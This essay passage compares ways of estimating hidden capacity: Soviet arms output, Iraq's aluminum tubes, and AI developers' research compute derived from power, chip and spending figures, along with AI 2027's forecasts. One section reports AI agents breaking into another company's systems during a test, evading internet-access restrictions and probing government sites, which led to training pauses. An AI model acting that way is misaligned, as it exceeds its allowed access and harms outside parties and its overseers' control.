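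The Soviets may have kept some of the space for a war. The economic historian Mark Harrison writes that Soviet leaders had concluded by the late 1920s that industrial power would decide modern wars as much as fighting spirit. A government that believes this has reason to keep more factories than it needs in peacetime. The Defense Department's booklet also said that the industry's growth and high output kept it ready for any contingency. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Soviet leadership never let arms plants sit idle and started a new weapon as each old one ended. That suggests the reserve consisted more of skilled workers and running production lines than of closed factories. Neither the booklet nor the 1989 memorandum includes a measurement of the unused space, so the size of any wartime reserve is a guess.

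Another explanation is that each weapon took more work. The 1989 memorandum attributed the decline partly to more complex weapons, which could often replace a larger number of older ones. If spending is level and each weapon costs 25% more, the same budget buys 20% fewer. A factory might then use all of its space and still deliver fewer weapons. This is consistent with the CIA's finding that weapons spending stayed level while the numbers fell, but partly because the CIA calculated spending from its own weapons counts and price estimates. A level total from fewer weapons means only that the analysts had assigned higher prices to the newer ones.

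Production problems were also partly to blame. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988) summarized a study for Congress that described worn-out machinery and poor steel throughout Soviet industry. At one typical plant, two-thirds of the equipment was at least 16 years old. Repair work occupied 27% of the country's metal-cutting machine tools. A quarter of all construction projects had been under way for 10 to 20 years, and a CIA analyst observed that new plants were often obsolete before they opened. That may explain some of the floor space, since outsiders can count a building for years before it produces anything. These figures describe Soviet industry as a whole, though, and the weapons plants had first claim on good materials.

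Tank production is also hard to reconcile with a general breakdown. Soviet factories made between 2,300 and 3,000 tanks a year from 1975 to 1983, more than 3,000 a year after that, and 3,550 in 1987. Output of bombers and cruise missiles generally rose as well, while production of the Scud-B, a short-range missile, fell from 1,000 a year in the mid-1970s to 200 or fewer in most of the 1980s. Different products were at different stages, and intercontinental missile production dropped in the early 1980s as older models ended and their replacements were just starting.

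The remaining explanation is a decision to spend less on weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, used the defense industry's money, managers and factories to help the civilian economy, and later announced a 20% cut in weapons purchases. But production of most weapons began to decline well before 1985. According to the memorandum, production up to 1988 probably depended more on the schedules of earlier programs than on recent political choices. The best-supported causes are therefore the greater complexity of weapons and the change from one generation to the next, and production problems probably contributed.

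The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, could not agree on how far output had fallen. The DIA had disputed the CIA's account of the slowdown, and in the mid-1980s it saw purchases growing again when the CIA saw little growth. The 1989 memorandum shows how such a disagreement could arise. The agencies agreed on more than 80% of the weapons it covered, but not on the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets across Europe.

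| SS-20 missiles produced | DIA | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 350 | 356 |
| 1983–85 | 355 | 97 |
| 1975–88 | 1,225 | 791 |

The agencies' estimates almost match for 1980–82, but in the next three years production falls by nearly three-quarters in the CIA's estimate and holds steady in the DIA's. A note in the memorandum explains part of the difference. The DIA's cumulative production figure included the missiles it thought the Soviets would need for refiring, meaning a second launch from the same launcher. The DIA was nevertheless confident that its estimate was no more than 15% above the true number, which implies that the Soviets had built at least 1,065.

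The Soviet Union declared about 650 of these missiles in December 1987, when it signed a treaty to eliminate them. The CIA estimated that it had built 781 by then, and the DIA estimated 1,180. Test and training launches could explain much of the gap between the declaration and the CIA's estimate, but for the DIA's estimate to be right, the Soviets must have used up, scrapped or hidden more than 500 missiles.

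### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Equipment can also be meant for something other than the product an analyst is worried about. In 2001 Iraq was trying to buy as many as 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminum alloy, and Jordanian authorities seized one shipment. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies called the tubes compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment program. A public CIA paper that month inferred output from the tubes, reasoning that a few tens of thousands of centrifuges made from them could enrich enough uranium for a couple of weapons a year.

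The analysts had some grounds for suspicion. The alloy was strong enough for a centrifuge, and international rules restricted its sale to Iraq for that reason. Iraq had also asked for more exact dimensions and offered a higher price than seemed necessary for an ordinary rocket.

The government's main centrifuge experts, at the Energy Department, had disagreed with the CIA analysts since the spring of 2001. The tubes were too narrow for an efficient rotor, and their walls, at 3.3 millimeters, were about three times as thick as those of the early centrifuge the analysts used for comparison. Before 1991 Iraq had worked on rotors of stronger steel and carbon fiber, so aluminum would have been a step backward. The tubes also matched the size and alloy of an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The experts accepted that someone could turn the tubes into centrifuges with enough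 work, but they thought Iraq probably hadn't bought them for that purpose.

The October 2002 estimate included this dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes and also argued that the evidence did not show an active nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department itself still thought, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its program, which made its objection easier to set aside. The Army's specialists on ground weapons, who could be expected to recognize a rocket part, told the other agencies that the tubes were a poor match for rockets.

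In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the head of the IAEA told the United Nations Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraqi weapons after the invasion, reached the same conclusion and found no sign that Iraq had restarted its centrifuge work after 1991. The tubes' exact dimensions apparently came from Iraqi engineers trying to make a rocket more accurate.

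The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that information available before the war had already indicated that the tubes were for rockets. A presidential commission agreed the following year and criticized the Army's specialists in particular. Neither conclusion depended on an error in the CIA's arithmetic. Tens of thousands of working centrifuges could have made enough uranium for a bomb or two a year, but Iraq used none of the tubes for centrifuges, so the output was zero.

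In 2002 the CIA and the Energy Department examined the same tubes. The Energy Department did better because its experts asked which use explained all of the tubes' features, while the CIA's analysts asked mainly whether they could be used in a centrifuge. Asking whether a particular use is possible is almost useless, because strong tubes, fast computers and large buildings can be used for many things.

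### Preparing for the worst and predicting it

Defenders of high estimates can reply that a government has to prepare for what an adversary could do, because intentions can change in a week and a missile force or air defense system takes years to build. They can also argue, like the estimators Garthoff described, that too much insurance is better than defeat. On this view, a forecast of 200 Soviet missiles was prudent even though only four appeared.

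The argument is sound as advice about preparation. Suppose that an adversary has a 10% chance of building 200 missiles and otherwise builds ten. The expected number is

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 29

Suppose also that preparing for 200 missiles costs $1 billion, and facing them unprepared would cost $20 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of facing 200 is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the chance is 10%, the government should prepare for 200 missiles, even though it will probably face ten.

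But this reasoning depends on knowing the probability. If analysts report only that the adversary will have 200, the government can't tell whether the chance of that is 10%, which justifies the expense, or 2%, which does not. It also can't use the same figure for other decisions, such as what to offer in arms negotiations. If the analysts have already raised their estimate to be safe, a military planner who adds another margin will guard against the same danger twice.

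Overestimates can also do more harm than an unneeded precaution. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird, and the corrected estimates did not give it a basis for choosing among them until 1962–63. In Iraq, the tubes became part of the public case for an invasion, and overestimating the danger is not the cautious mistake when the response to a suspected weapon is war.

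Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, proposed a better form of estimate in June 1961. In a footnote that Parkinson and Potter quote, he asked for two figures, "the largest ICBM force which the USSR could have" and the probable one. His own estimate for mid-1961, 75 to 125 missiles, was higher than the main estimate and no more accurate. But given both figures, readers could have prepared for the larger force without believing it existed.

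## Estimating an AI developer's research computing from power, chips and spending

AI developers rarely publish how much computing their researchers use. Outsiders estimate it from electric power, chip sales and budgets, much as the CIA's analysts once measured the roofs of aircraft plants. They want to know a developer's research compute, the computing capacity it spends on experiments, training and research and not on serving customers:

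research compute = total computing capacity × share used for research

The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines it by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but low-precision, with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures rated capacity, so a chip counts in full whether it is training a model or idle.

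### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed that its data centers could use 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the steps for converting the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

The 1.9 gigawatts could be the power that the computers draw, called IT power, or the power that enters the whole building, which also runs the cooling and can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes that figure and partly because the alternative would imply a surprisingly small fleet, just over a million H100e. The second reason is sensible but a little circular, since it uses an expectation about the fleet's size to decide how to read the evidence for that size.

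Epoch AI then allows for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own figure.

| Correction to the disclosed 1,900 megawatts | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0 | −34 to +34 megawatts |
| IT power or whole-building power | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to × 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to × 1.20 |
| Corrected IT power | 1,950 megawatts | 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts |

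Epoch AI next divides the power among types of chip. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold. Suppose that OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60% of the power sold, so OpenAI gets 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s, or 40,000 of each chip. Epoch AI also allows a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and the day it starts work. Nvidia began selling a more efficient generation, Blackwell, around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means that OpenAI had fewer Blackwell chips in use by the end of 2025.

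With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI's model implies that OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. Such a group supplies 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e and draws about 4,240 watts, so a simplified version of the calculation is

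1,950,000,000 watts ÷ 4,240 × 4.01 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

The full model also includes older, less efficient chips, and its central estimate is lower, at 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI calculates this interval by drawing a random value for every uncertain input, many times, and taking the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. The interval is only as reliable as the ranges chosen for the inputs, and some of those are guesses.

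The mix of chips matters almost as much as the power. If every chip had been an H100, 1,950 megawatts would have run about 1.34 million H100e, compared with about 2.36 million if every chip had been a GB200. Analysts who estimated Soviet uranium enrichment from its electricity use faced a much worse version of this problem once centrifuges came into use.

### From the rental bill to chips

OpenAI rents its chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so an outsider can also work from its bill:

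H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at the end of 2024. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion the next. From these totals Epoch AI estimates that by the end of December 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, and that it paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour. That gives

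$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100e

Using the 2024 total instead of the December rate would give about 146,000, because the bill grew so fast that the year's average was well below the December level.

For OpenAI, which reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, Epoch AI tried both methods.

| OpenAI's capacity (H100e) | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
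| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two methods agree closely for 2025, which supports the estimate because chip prices and chip wattages come from different evidence. But the spending figure for 2024 is about a third higher than the power figure, so the methods give different growth rates for OpenAI's capacity in 2025, 4.5-fold by power and 3.2-fold by spending. Epoch AI prefers the power figures, which need fewer assumptions.

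Prices are a particular weakness of the spending method. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, and part of its larger neighbor, Colossus 2. At the 2024 price, that much money would rent about 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures leave nearly all of Colossus 2 with SpaceX's own AI lab. If they are right, an analyst using the 2024 price would estimate about three times as much computing as Anthropic actually rented.

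The spending reports themselves have been fairly accurate. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI cited reports that the company planned to spend around $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the actual figure as $5.6 billion, taken from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public.

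Contracts for future computing are a much poorer guide to present capacity. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the deals named in the same prospectus and gets roughly $800 billion, but that sum mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. Much of the contracted capacity will not arrive until 2027 or later, and Anthropic can cancel some of it.

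Revenue would mislead an outsider in the same direction. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, but its computing costs had risen only 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. An analyst who assumed that the number of chips had grown in line with sales would have expected almost 15 times as many, although computing costs had only quadrupled.

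### Anthropic's power and spending disagree

Anthropic's $6.8 billion cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. But OpenAI told investors in a leaked memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. If capacity were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI, starting from the power figure, estimates 1.19 million, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. The spending-based figure is below that range.

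Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Most of Anthropic's growth in capacity may have come late in the year, adding a lot to the year-end total but little to the annual bill. Its chips may have been cheaper, since many were Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's. They may also have done less computing per watt. Or the power figure and the bill may have covered different things.

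Epoch AI's other estimates allow a check. Its 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic already reflects the lower efficiency of Trainium chips and is still 68% of OpenAI's total, so efficiency explains only a little. If both fleets grew at a steady percentage rate through 2025, Anthropic's average over the year was about 63% of OpenAI's. For its spending to be 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic would have had to pay about a third less per unit of computing. That is plausible for cheaper chips, and the discount could be smaller if much of the capacity arrived in the last few months. The check is rough because the starting figure for Anthropic is itself derived from spending.

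The chips installed at two Amazon sites favor the higher estimate. Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at an Indiana campus built for Anthropic. It had roughly 200,000 H100e more at a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably also used. If Anthropic's total was only 730,000 H100e, these two sites would account for nearly all of it, yet Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere. The memo should be treated with caution because a rival wrote it for its own investors, but a rival would more likely understate Anthropic's capacity than exaggerate it.

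### Who owns the chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Counting chips by owner would therefore miss almost all of their computing and credit too much to Google, Meta and SpaceX.

Google is the extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Google DeepMind, its AI lab, had the use of far less:

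5.0 million owned × 0.69 running × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the rest, an average of 46%. Google has not confirmed either percentage, so the interval for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million. An analyst who attributed all the computing Google owned to DeepMind would have overestimated DeepMind's computing by a factor of about three.

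Meta uses some of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. It owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI's central guess is that Meta's AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had about half of the running chips, but Epoch considers anything from a third to four-fifths plausible. With some rented capacity, the lab's total comes to about a million H100e. Estimating the military output of Soviet arms factories that also made washing machines involved the same problem of dividing capacity between uses.

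SpaceX had bought the AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and SpaceX's Colossus data centers supplied nearly all of that lab's computing. By the middle of 2026 the data centers had about 1.4 million H100e, but after the deal with Anthropic only about 1.1 million was left for SpaceXAI. Colossus 1 had passed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, a competitor, and satellite images would not have shown the change. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

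These arrangements can change quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end the SpaceX–Anthropic deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply and compete with it, could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic plans to lease more data centers directly, which should make its capacity less dependent on competitors.

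Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI leaves this computing out of its estimate for OpenAI because Microsoft pays for it. Including it might raise the estimate by as much as a quarter. Epoch AI does include it for Anthropic, where it is perhaps a tenth of the total, because Anthropic pays for it. The two estimates therefore cover slightly different things, so small differences between them may not mean much.

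### How much goes to research

Even a perfect count of the chips a developer uses would not show how many go to research. That share has varied widely between companies and from year to year.

| Developer and period | Computing bill | Share for research and development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About three-quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At least 52% |
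| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% |

OpenAI's 2024 share is its estimated research spending, about $5 billion, divided by the total bill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 split as roughly even. Anthropic's figure for all of 2025 comes from press reports, which Epoch AI interprets as showing $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

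OpenAI's research share fell as ChatGPT's audience grew. The company's total bill rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while its research spending rose about 1.6-fold, from $5 billion to $8 billion. This pattern would have misled an outsider about Anthropic. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, but the share of its computing that served customers fell.

The newest figures, from Anthropic's prospectus, are the best evidence about any large developer, but they measure research only loosely. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most another $640 million went to free access to Claude and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's staff, and not all of that is research. Anthropic also treats its chips as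 "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides their cost among those workloads.

The share of chips used for research can change how two developers compare. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's total capacity. If 60% of Anthropic's chips and half of OpenAI's went to research, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100e of research compute and OpenAI had about 870,000, which puts Anthropic at 82% of OpenAI's level. This assumes that each company divided its chips at the end of the year in the same proportions as its spending over the whole year.

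Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, the ones that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, or roughly $500 million. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, based on spending from mid-2024 to the autumn of 2025.

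They priced each final run with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips achieved 25% of their peak. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.2 million. The cost would be $3.7 million at 15% of peak and $1.6 million at 35%.

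Someone who knew only the cost of the final runs could try to estimate the whole research budget from it. Using OpenAI's ratio, the budget would be about ten times that cost, but using MiniMax's, it would be only about four and a half times. MiniMax's ratio is also shaky because one video model accounted for about 40% of its training total. Without that model's family, the share of the budget spent on final runs falls to about 12%. OpenAI's ratio is now mainly of historical interest, because its fleet more than quadrupled the following year and it may not have kept dividing its research budget in the same way.

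### Idle chips and slow chips

Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver a chip, but the buyer still has to install it, connect it and supply it with power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies worldwide had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of about 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

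Such short delays matter because the stock of chips is growing so fast. When the stock triples every year, the share that is already running after a delay of t years is

share running = 1 ÷ 3^t

which is 76% for a quarter and 58% for half a year. If the stock grew by only 10% a year, a delay of one quarter would leave 98% of the chips running.

Evidence on delays is thin. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Racks of GB200 chips overheated in early 2025, which reportedly delayed many installations by months. A power shortage can also leave chips in storage. Epoch AI argues that long shortages would eventually reduce chip sales, because companies would stop buying chips they couldn't use. That sounds right for a lasting shortage, but companies may stockpile for a while to keep their place in the queue for chips,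 and sales would then overstate the capacity in use. The problem is smaller for OpenAI, because the power it discloses is for working data centers. Even for OpenAI, though, Epoch AI's figures measure the computing available, including chips that are idle between jobs.

Working chips also run well below their rated speed. For the final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieved 15% to 35% of their peak in the main stage of training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Both companies used a restricted type of Nvidia chip, so these assumptions may not fit OpenAI or Anthropic.

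Much of the loss occurs because the chip's arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time for each stage as whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the movement of data. It fits this formula to 111 test runs of an openly available Chinese model. The chips reached about 65% of their rated speed for arithmetic and about 30% of their rated speed for moving data. Reinforcement learning requires models to write a lot of text, so memory often limits it, but the H100e counts only arithmetic.

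A fleet of 1,000 H100e therefore does the work of 350 chips at full speed if it runs at 35% of full speed, and of 50 if it runs at 5%. A developer that moved its researchers from the main stage of training to reinforcement learning might perform far fewer operations with the same chips, though the new work may be more valuable. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments generally use chips less fully than final runs, because researchers wait between jobs, fix errors and restart failed runs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the operations than of the money.

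### When developers pause their own training

Developers sometimes choose not to use available chips. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks in August it paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28. These pauses followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

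OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

An outsider could not have detected any of this from power, chips or spending. OpenAI had the same data centers during the pauses as before them. Several of Anthropic's largest contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, so its bill would hardly fall during a pause. A developer can also use the idle chips for other work. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could easily have used spare capacity to serve them.

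A short pause has little effect on the yearly total. If half of a developer's research chips stood idle for two weeks, the developer would lose about 8% of its research compute for that quarter and 2% for the year. That is much less than the uncertainty about how many chips it has. If the same chips stood idle for six months, it would lose 25% of the year's research compute.

The hold on OpenAI's largest run ended on August 28, but it is unclear whether the September pause has ended. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't observe that confidence, so they will have to rely on the company to announce a restart or release a new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus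 that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. That is one commentator's reading of Anthropic's intentions, which could change without the company buying or selling any chips.

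## From research computing to research speed

Outsiders who estimate a developer's research compute want to know how quickly it improves its methods and models. They cannot infer that speed directly from the number of chips its researchers have, because compute is only an input to research.

Until recently, chips contributed to research mainly by running experiments. A researcher trained a small model to test an idea, then studied the result. Now chips also run AI agents, programs that write code, launch experiments and analyze the results with little supervision. The same chips can therefore be used either to run experiments or to do work that researchers would otherwise do.

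This change was fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023–25, and agents writing and editing entire files in 2025–26. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but the growth alone does not show where it ended.

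To see how the two uses compete, we can apply the general production formula to experiments and labor, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Suppose agents running on a tenth of a developer's research chips do as much work as its entire human staff.

| Share of research chips running agents | Experiments | Labor | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
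| 10% | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| 16% | 0.84 | 2.6 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.92 |

Although an outsider would count the same number of chips in every row, output rises by about a quarter and then falls, because the additional agents take chips away from the experiments they need.

### How *AI 2027* turns chips into AI researchers

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027. Its supporting documents contain an unusually complete capacity estimate, which starts from the world's supply of chips and ends with a rate of progress. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, covers the steps from chips to AI researchers:

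AI researchers = world's chips × company's share × share running AI researchers × copies per chip

For the end of 2027, the first three terms give

100 million H100e × 15% × 6% = 900,000 H100e

which Dean rounds to a million. He also labels his confidence in each part of the forecast.

| Step | Forecast for late 2027 | Dean's label |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips | 100 million H100e | Uncertain but informed |
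| Leading company's share | 15–20% | Uncertain but informed |
| Share running AI researchers | 6% | A best guess, not an informed forecast |
| Copies and speed | 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second | Uncertain but informed |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The label on the last row seems too strong, because the number of copies depends on the guess in the row above.

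Dean defends the first step with an analysis of bottlenecks in chip manufacturing. He found plenty of spare capacity for making the chips, but less for making memory and packaging it with them. He expected capacity in both to double every year, then reduced that to about 1.65 times a year to allow for harder manufacturing. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, as they had in the past. For the company's share, he assumed that AI developers would earn tens of billions of dollars a year and that investors would keep building data centers for them.

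These early steps have been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected a world total of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had bought about 20 million. He expected the leading developer to use an average of one million during 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate between Epoch AI's estimates for the start and end of that year, it averaged about 900,000.

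The allocation is harder to defend. Dean thought OpenAI had used 4% of its computing for research experiments in 2024 and 1% for running AI systems that helped its researchers. He expected these shares to reach 35% and 6% at the leading company by late 2027. He kept the second figure low because running more AI systems would leave too few chips for experiments. That reasoning is sensible, but it does not explain why the share should be 6% rather than 3% or 15%.

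To get from chips to copies, Dean imagined a future chip with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with ten trillion parameters would fill 5 terabytes. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes would remain for the text that each copy was working on, at about 25 gigabytes a copy:

11,000 gigabytes ÷ 25 gigabytes = 440 copies

To write one more token for every copy, the chip has to read the model and all the working text, 16 terabytes in total. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy can write 45 tokens a second. The company could instead spread the model across ten chips and run only ten copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second.

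One chip therefore supports 440 slow researchers or a single fast one. Together, the slow ones write 19,800 tokens a second, almost 15 times as many as the fast one. Dean "naively" assumed a company would value having more researchers and having faster ones about equally. His forecast of 600,000 copies depends on that assumption, on a chip that nobody had designed yet, and on AI-driven improvements that shrink the model to two trillion parameters by the end of the year.

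This arithmetic does not show that a copy can do a researcher's job. Dean takes that from the rest of the scenario, and he acknowledges that his later steps depend on the scenario's rapid progress in AI capabilities. If the models could write code but not choose good experiments, the same chips would still run 600,000 copies, but the company would have far fewer useful researchers.

### From more researchers to faster research

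*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how much these AI researchers would speed up progress. It starts with a "superhuman coder", a system that matches the best human programmer at 30 times the speed, with 30 copies for every human researcher. It supposes this makes coding about 100 times faster. But people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next, so it estimates that AI software progress would be only five times faster.

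Computer scientists express this kind of limit as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the accelerated task took, and s is how many times faster that task becomes. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.98 times faster. For the project to become five times faster, coding would have to take about 81% of the original time.

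Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that a developer with abundant programmers would use its chips better. It could give them all to the most valuable project for a while, which they think would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer chips on programming errors (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract a little because copies of one system share the same blind spots. Together these factors give 5.8, which they lower to five and call "just a guess."

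They used the same method for the next stage, a system that also matches the best human researchers. Multiplying the separate factors gave a speed-up of 417, which seemed too high to them, so they used 25 instead, based on surveys. Rejecting 417 was reasonable, but it also casts doubt on the factor of five, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to lower it.

The surveys asked researchers how they would fare with more or less computing. In an informal online poll of 185 people, the typical answer was that ten times as much would make their work somewhat less than twice as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 0.6 times their current speed with a tenth as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 0.4 because leading developers do more compute-intensive work. They then reasoned that people working 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth as much computing for each hour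 of thought, which would cut their progress per hour to 22%. The overall speed-up would be

30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

Further adjustments for extra copies, greater skill and less variety brought this to about 26.

These answers roughly fit the general production formula with an elasticity of 0.77 and a weight of 0.32 on computing. With these values, the formula gives 0.4 times the output with a tenth of the chips, 1.8 times with ten times as many, and the same 22% with a thirtieth. It also implies that without more chips, no amount of labor could raise output more than about 45-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast speed-ups of 250 and then 2,000 for still more capable systems.

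Kokotajlo and Lifland get past that kind of ceiling by assuming that such systems would choose much better experiments and so learn more from each one. A survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gives this some support. The median respondent thought that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only average researchers. But Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the choice of experiments alone could improve by a factor of at least 1,000 beyond the best humans, and no survey of human researchers can test that.

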